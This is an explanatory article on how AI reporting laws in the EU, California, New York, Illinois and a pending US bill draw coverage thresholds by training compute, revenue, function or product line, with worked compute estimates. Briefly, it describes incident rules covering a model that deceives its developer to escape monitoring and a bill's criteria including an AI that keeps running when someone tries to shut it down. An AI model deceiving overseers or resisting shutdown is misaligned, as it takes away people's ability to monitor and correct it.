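# Drawing the boundary of AI reporting rules by function or by product line

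## What a reporting threshold is and how current laws set one

AI reporting rules are laws that require companies developing artificial intelligence to tell a public authority that a model exists, how they tested it, or that something has gone wrong with it. Each law applies only to some models and companies, usually determined mainly by a reporting threshold, the line above which a developer must report itself or its product. As of December 2026, such rules are in force in the European Union and California. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and a federal bill is pending in the US Congress.

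Suppose a company has finished training a language model and plans to release it in February 2027 to customers in Europe and the United States. Training took 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the company earned $200 million in 2026. It will offer the model to the public as a chat assistant and rent access to other firms that will build their own software on it. Before the release, its lawyers must find out whether the company has to notify any authority about the model. The answer depends on how much computation the training used, what the model can do and how much the company earns, and it differs between EU and New York law.

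### Models, systems and products

A model is the trained program, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is a model plus the software around it, for example a chat window, a content filter and a search tool. A product is what the company sells. Dozens of products can use the same model, and a product can use several models. In the example above, the chat assistant and the rented access are two products that use the same model.

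Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Lawmakers write these large totals as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times that.

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and developers measure it by testing. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a law can use compute as a stand-in for capability, but the link is loose. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that in distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model takes on much of the larger one's behaviour at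 a fraction of the cost.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can then alter the model and run it on their own machines, outside the original developer's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the release of a model's weights among the changes that can call for a new risk assessment.

### The two parts of a coverage boundary

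A law's coverage boundary is the whole test for whether the law applies. It has two parts: a definition of the kind of thing covered and a size threshold. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "foundation model" as a model that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model above that threshold is a "frontier model", and the Act's duties apply only to frontier models and their developers. California's definition has the same elements, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

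Both parts affect which models the law covers. A weather model that could only forecast the weather would fall outside the New York law however much compute its developer used on it. The European Commission gives a similar example in its guidelines on the EU AI Act. The Commission treats a model that can generate text, and that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, as probably a general-purpose model, the EU's term for a model able to do many different tasks. But a model that meets this description and can only transcribe speech competently is not general-purpose, according to the passage reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

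A threshold can measure the size of the company as well as the size of the model. New York, California and Illinois do both, and apply their heaviest duties only to a "large frontier developer" with annual revenue above $500 million. New York includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a small subsidiary of a large group still counts as large. The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into three tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the middle tier begins at revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both measured over the preceding 36 months. The top tier begins at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

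### Function, product line and measured input

One way lawmakers can word such a boundary is with a functional definition, which draws it by what a system can do or what people use it for. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the top class, models with "systemic risk", if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is functional throughout, although it is a ban and not a reporting law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's criteria for superintelligence, which include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

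A product-line definition names categories of product, service or business. For example, Utah's House Bill 286 would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had 1 million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This definition also combines a kind of thing (a chatbot within children's reach) with a size (the number of users). The EU's rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products are a larger example, which a package of amendments has postponed to 2 August 2028.

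The remaining option is to base the threshold on a proxy for function that developers can measure. The proxy is usually training compute, and the FRONTIER Act also uses spending on AI development.

Most laws mix these approaches. New York's definition describes function with the words "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" and then adds a compute figure. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can try to rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

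### The rules in late 2026

The EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers must notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports.

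California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Reports of safety incidents under the law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026 (National Law Review). The US federal government so far has only a voluntary arrangement, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

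| Rule and status, December 2026 | Unit covered | Trigger | What the developer must report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities (presumption above 10^25 FLOP), or designation by the Commission | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, with the compute estimate and the method behind it | EU AI Act; PPC Land |
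| California SB 53: in force | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Critical safety incidents, to the state; a public transparency report for each new model | Orrick; California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: in effect from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, a disclosure statement every two years and, normally every three months, a summary of risks from internal use | New York State Legislature |
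| Illinois SB 315: in effect from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California | Compute threshold; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, a disclosure statement and the results of a yearly independent audit | National Law Review |
| Executive Order 14409: in force, voluntary | AI model | Score on classified tests of cyber capability | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government early access for up to 30 days | Federal Register |
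| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): pending in the House | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Incidents, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce; from large developers, registration, an audit report and reports of catastrophic risk | Rep. Trahan's office |

The last row is the least settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would bar states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte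 had not agreed to the changes by the end of that month. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The rules also differ in what triggers a report. In the EU, crossing the compute line is enough. Under the state laws, a developer that crosses the line takes on several duties that only require it to publish documents on its own website, along with others such as reporting incidents to the state. Only New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file that identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons.

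The definition of an incident also varies. In New York, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, any unauthorized access to the weights would be enough. Both texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

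The company with the 4 × 10^25 model is over the EU threshold and must notify the Commission. The notice was probably due well before the release date, because the two weeks start when the provider meets the threshold or expects to meet it. In California, New York and Illinois, the company has no frontier model and so no duties under these laws. If it used another 7 × 10^25 operations for further training after release, the model could become a frontier model in California and New York, because both states add later training to the original run and the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. The state laws would apply even if the company's offices were elsewhere, since they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, according to an analysis on Mondaq. But with $200 million in revenue, the company would face only the lighter duties of publishing a short transparency report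 and reporting incidents.

### Where the figure of 10^26 comes from

The threshold of 10^26 operations that recurs in the American rules predates all of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 first used it in October 2023 to trigger certain obligations, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass the threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

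California's legislature adopted the order's compute figure in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The figure also appears in the FRONTIER Act and in a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026. Trump's June 2026 order contains no compute figure.

The research group Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above the 10^26 line would grow to roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators also considered models below the line. In the findings attached to SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may be needed then.

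## Choosing the purpose of the report and the unit it covers

Before picking a figure such as 10^26, a drafter has to decide how the authority will use the reports and what each report will describe, which is the unit of the rule. The unit can be a model, a deployed system, a product, a company or a computing cluster (a large group of chips connected to work on one job). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers start from regulatory intent and choose a threshold to match it. For example, a rule meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, while a rule against misuse could use the results of tests for the dangerous skill. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California report after he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. SB 53 adopts part of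 the report's advice.

### What the authority wants to know

Reporting rules serve at least four purposes, one of which is early warning of dangerous capabilities. An authority that wants time to react has to hear about a model before its release, preferably during training, when there is no product and there are no users to count. Developers also use new models internally before they sell them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points to evidence that such models can reach dangerous capability levels before the public has access to them. For early warning, then, the unit has to be the model or the company training it.

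In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants a national register of frontier models because governments cannot regulate what they do not know about. In 2023 she and two co-authors suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government lacked knowledge of anything larger, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

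Incident data needs a different unit, because much of the harm occurs when people use a system. A chat assistant and a hospital's scheduling program can run on the same model and fail in different ways, and the hospital may notice a failure that the developer never hears about. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

Other rules protect people affected by decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. The right unit for these rules is a system in a particular use, because the authority needs to know which employer, bank or insurer uses the system and for which decision. The size of the model hardly matters, since a bank can reject loan applicants with a small scoring program as well as with a large one.

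A government may also want to know how much computing capacity exists and who controls it. For that purpose, the unit has to be the cluster, because a list of finished models would leave out any chips that could train the next model but are currently used for something else.

### What each unit shows and hides

The authority can learn from a report about a model how much compute and data went into training, which tests the developer ran and what the results were. Hadfield's register would hold such facts in confidence. But the report leaves out what happens after training. A developer can often get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which takes more inference compute (the operations used to run a model rather than train it). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that training triggers every existing compute-threshold regime and that none attaches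 a duty to inference.

Checking a report about a model is also hard. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers supply, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check in any of the three. Hadfield would require businesses that buy access to a model to verify its registration, much as employers verify new workers' permits, and would penalize those that fail to. This would expose unregistered models but not false figures in registered ones.

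If the report covers the deployed system, the authority learns about the tools, filters and teams of model copies that users encounter, and outsiders can test much of this through ordinary access. But deployed systems change often. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, developers sometimes change how copies of a model work together, or how much it costs to run, and give outside assessors access only after the change is live. Such a rule also misses anything the company has built but not yet deployed.

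A report about a product or service shows how many people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. However, user counts exist only after launch, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it. The authority would need another way to monitor the market.

If the unit is the company, the authority can ask about matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company vets its staff, protects its research and uses AI internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessors look mostly at models and usually lack access to this kind of information. Inspectors and whistleblowers can check some of it. A company-based rule is most likely to miss a small developer with a powerful model, though that depends on the criteria for choosing companies.

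President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters as well as models. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their full rate. Such a report shows who could train a frontier model, but not whether anyone is doing so. The data centre's operator is well placed to check the report. SB 1047 would have gone further and made operators assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

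### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for covering large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the company should be the main unit of regulation for frontier AI. Under entity-based regulation, a company takes on duties when it meets some condition, such as a level of spending, and the duties apply to its activities as a whole. They would leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

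They start with the report's purpose. Nobody yet knows how large the risks of frontier AI are or how to measure them, so they think a chief task of regulation is to gather evidence. To write a law that applies only to models with certain dangerous properties, lawmakers would have to settle in advance the questions the law is supposed to help answer. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

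A measurable proxy such as training compute avoids that difficulty but can miss capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that generates reasoning before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to keep finding ways to build capable models with less training compute, and regulators to have trouble keeping up.

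They add that some risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a developer has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Both could pass under a rule that applies to each model separately.

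They think use-based rules do no better, because a tendency to deceive would arise in training, and the customer who buys the model cannot detect or fix it. Such rules also burden many businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

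Ball and Ramakrishnan think banking regulation is a better model for AI than drug approval. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, since drug development is slow and a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Many banking rules apply to the bank itself, because a failure in its internal processes can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks because developers keep changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways to break them.

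Their sample definition treats research and development as "covered" if it is meant to create advanced models, trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. A covered frontier developer is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they say a law could count only spending on compute.

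If a report covers a whole company rather than a single model, nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update models, so a duty to report each "new" one can lead to disputes over which changes qualify. A covered company could report at fixed intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. Between those dates, it would report decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, however it labeled them.

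Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to their approach. The first is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have doctrines for treating related companies as one, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a sham division would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers who spend far less. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate by itself, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

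### The California Report's case against company thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues had taken a less favourable view of company thresholds a few weeks earlier. They sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer (headcount, for example), the resources used to make the model (training compute or money), the model itself (test results) or its impact (number of users). They found generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable in the current AI industry. Small firms can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A threshold on the size of the whole business could also cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

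The California Report warns against customary measures of company size that ignore the specifics of AI. That objection does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, which counts only spending on advanced AI, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI experiments would fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, however large its balance sheet.

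The DeepSeek problem is harder for Ball and Ramakrishnan. They criticise compute thresholds because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, but those algorithms also let developers do more with less money, so a spending threshold should go out of date for a similar reason. It may do so more slowly if the leading companies spend whatever they save on further research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of leading companies to change less quickly than the models, but they offer no measurements to support this.

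Their definition also brings back some of the difficulty they wanted to avoid. To add up its covered spending, a company has to decide which projects aim at broad, human-level ability, and a robotics or chip design team could be counted either way. Outsiders would struggle to check the answer, since published accounts divide a company into business segments that need not match its AI work. Bommasani and colleagues noted the related problem that monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers.

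Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good case for imposing duties on the company as a whole, because the thefts, sabotage and combined risks they describe would not appear in a report about one model. Their case for using spending alone to decide which companies have those duties is weaker. A law can impose company-wide duties without using spending to decide who has them, and they discuss a version that would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and would regulate all of that developer's risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step.

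### How SB 53 combines a model test with a revenue test

California's SB 53 comes close to that version. Suppose a retailer with $40 billion in revenue licenses a chatbot from an AI developer. The law does not apply to the retailer because it has trained no frontier model. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties: a short transparency report, and incident reports within 15 days of discovery. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a developer with the same model and $600 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

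The revenue test was a late addition to California's SB 53. In July 2025 the bill defined a large developer by compute alone, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee's later paper, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. New York's bill classified developers by compute at the time, and Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) warned that the two states might cover different companies. New York later adopted California's test, with an exemption for academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

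Revenue is meant to measure a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance, not the danger it poses. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. It also notes that about 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. This second point has little force against SB 53, as the post largely accepts, because these companies have no duties unless they train a frontier model, and nearly all of them will find it cheaper to license one.

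SB 53's revenue test can miss developers that train very large models. It uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would keep the lighter duties until the end of 2027, during what might be its fastest growth. A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count toward the start-up's total, however wealthy the investor is. Americans for Responsible Innovation would replace the revenue test with a spending test, which would cover developers that have a model of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. That would include a heavily funded company with few customers, but still leave out a university group or small firm that reached 10^26 operations while spending less than $100 million.

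SB 53 also still ties some requirements to models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would criticise. The law requires a frontier developer to report incidents involving its frontier models, but only encourages reports about its smaller models. An incident with a small model distilled from a large one could therefore go unreported even though the company is covered. The cybersecurity part of the safety framework covers the theft or alteration of model weights, but not the theft of a training algorithm.

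### The costs of covering too much and too little

In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 was both too narrow and too broad. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

Covering too much costs both companies and the authority money. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that start-ups unable to afford even a light audit might not launch their products. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing compulsory cyber-incident reports at the US cybersecurity agency CISA would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also warn that, in other fields, overly broad criteria have sometimes buried the useful reports. If the number of models above 10^26 operations grows as Epoch AI projects, an agency with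 the same staff would have less than a sixth as much time for each model in 2030 as in 2027.

When a law covers too little, the agency does not hear about a dangerous system until it causes harm, and the public may assume that someone is monitoring it. This error is harder to notice than covering too much, because the agency has no record of the reports it never received. For example, a law limited to general-purpose models would leave out a model trained on biological data, which could be dangerous in that field even if it scored poorly on tests of general ability.

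If a developer must meet both a compute test and a revenue test, as for the heavier duties in SB 53, the law covers fewer companies and is more likely to miss a dangerous one. If meeting either test is enough, more companies report and more of the reports are unnecessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests the either-test approach for dangerous narrow systems, with one threshold for general capability and separate ones for particular risks.

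The right balance also depends on what the law requires. Hadfield's register would require disclosure but no new tests, so registering a harmless model wastes little and a drafter can set a low threshold. A yearly independent audit is much more expensive and justifies a higher threshold. The two tiers in SB 53 follow this logic, though they sort companies by revenue rather than by the risk of their models.

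### Three tests for a good definition

California's legislature wrote down what it wants from a definition. Section 22757.14(b) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, lists the points the department must weigh in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. Two of them concern consultation and consistency with federal law. The other three apply to any coverage boundary, and match considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had set out:

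- **Early determination.** Can a developer find out before it starts to train or deploy a model whether the law will cover it?
- **Simplicity.** How complicated is it to work out the answer?
- **External verifiability.** Can someone other than the developer check it?

The table applies these tests to the quantities discussed so far. The entries for compute, test results and users largely follow Bommasani and colleagues.

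| Quantity | Known in advance? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Mostly; affiliates complicate it | Yes, if the company publishes accounts |
| Spending on advanced AI | Yes, from the budget | No; the company must separate this work from the rest | Only with access to internal records |
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Partly; counting methods exist, but new training techniques complicate them | Possibly, by whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
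| Results of capability tests | No, only after training | No; experts disagree on which tests to trust | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | No, only after release | For a hosted service, mostly; for an open-weight model, no | In part |

Revenue does best on all three tests but is least related to danger. A model's test results are most closely related to danger, but the developer cannot know them until the model exists. The three tests measure how easy a definition is to apply, so a drafter needs accuracy as a fourth. The statute addresses accuracy separately by giving the department the task of keeping the definitions focused on models and developers at the frontier.

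Of the three, external verifiability is the one current laws meet least well. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them and met with what researchers called "null compliance". Few companies reported, and outsiders could not tell which of the others were exempt and which were ignoring the rule.

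## Drawing the line by training compute

A reporting threshold based on training compute is a compromise between one based on revenue and one based on test results. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and it gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

### Why lawmakers use an input as a stand-in for function

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by function, but companies cannot easily apply words such as "significant generality" to their own models, so the European Commission had to supply a practical test. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it chose training compute partly because general-purpose models vary so much that it did not think it could list the tasks such a model must perform. The Commission also wanted a simple test, because many companies have to find out whether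 they are covered, and it considered compute reasonably straightforward to estimate.

Training compute is related to function because of how language models learn. During training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. Experiments show that loss falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and compute, a pattern described by formulas called scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when the scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing scoring. But a rule about dangerous skills may need that kind of scoring, since a recipe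 for a weapon either works or doesn't. An authority can use compute to sort models roughly by ability, but not to predict when a particular skill will appear.

Lawmakers could also count parameters or training data, but the amount of training computation depends on both. One model in the Commission's sample of small models has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens. Counting parameters would rank the first model higher, even though the second received more training.

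### Two ways to estimate the figure

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

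Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU threshold for systemic-risk models and well below the American threshold of 10^26. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. It would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

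Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for these P should be the number of parameters active for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^24. A lawyer who used the total number of parameters would get 5.4 × 10^25 and notify the Commission unnecessarily.

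The second method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reach on average. The Commission takes the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. A run on 16,000 of these chips for 70 days, at 40% of peak speed, would take about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total as for the Llama model. The data centre's operator can apply this method without knowing anything about the model. The method's weak point is the estimate of U. If the chips averaged 30% rather than 40%, the total would be 2.9 × 10^25.

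The Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore actually use up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. All operations count equally, including those that use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The Commission tells providers with an estimate below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute during and after training, and to notify it if the total reaches the threshold.

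Both the EU and California expect developers to know early whether a model will cross the compute threshold. EU providers should estimate the compute before the large training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. According to AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a foundation model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if the run has not yet reached that amount.

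### What a developer has to count

The formula covers only the main training run, usually called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can use models to write text, called synthetic data, for training other models or later versions of the same one.

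The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 line is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower 10^23 line, they should count only compute that directly changes the parameters. SB 53 has a single sentence on the subject, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

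| Computation | Does it count toward the EU's 10^25? | Does it count toward SB 53's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule | Yes, by name |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Silent |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | Silent |
| Failed experiments | No, if they only taught the researchers something | Silent |
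| Training the larger model used for distillation | No | Silent |
| Safety tests | No | Silent |

Under the EU rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find those 10. But if the developer tries out a new kind of synthetic data, finds it useless and throws it away, it can leave out the compute for the whole experiment.

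Neither text explicitly mentions failed pre-training runs. Under the EU rule, a run that a developer abandons and restarts from scratch would seem to be an experiment and stay out of the total. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the training up to that copy should count because it is still reflected in the parameters. Under SB 53, the answer depends on how the developer reads "the original training run".

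California's SB 53 doesn't say whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward a model's total, and this could determine whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate private training data. If the data generation counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the developer has a frontier model. If it doesn't, the total is 9.2 × 10^25 and the developer has no duties under the law. Two companies could do identical work and reach different conclusions, both based on defensible readings of the statute.

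The EU rule is clearer but has a gap for distillation. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens of private text, then trains a smaller model on that text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer has to count roughly 8 × 10^23 operations for the text. The developer doesn't have to count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from them. But if the rule included those operations, almost any small model distilled from a frontier model would exceed the threshold, however modest its abilities.

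In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would count only pre-training compute. They note that the scaling laws describe pre-training, so there is no comparable evidence for a total that includes other kinds of work. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, and would have to recalculate the total each time.

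This position was reasonable in 2024 but is much harder to defend now. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the lower end of that range, the 70-billion-parameter model above could perform like one trained with about 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate each attempt before learning from it. A count limited to pre-training would therefore leave out a growing share of the training compute. Drafters would do better to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, and to say so in the text of the rule.

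### Thresholds that differ by kind of model

To count as general-purpose under the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold, a model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language because a model that can use it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

The figure of 10^23 comes from eight models of roughly one billion parameters, the size that the AI Act's preamble associates with general-purpose models. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its earlier examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

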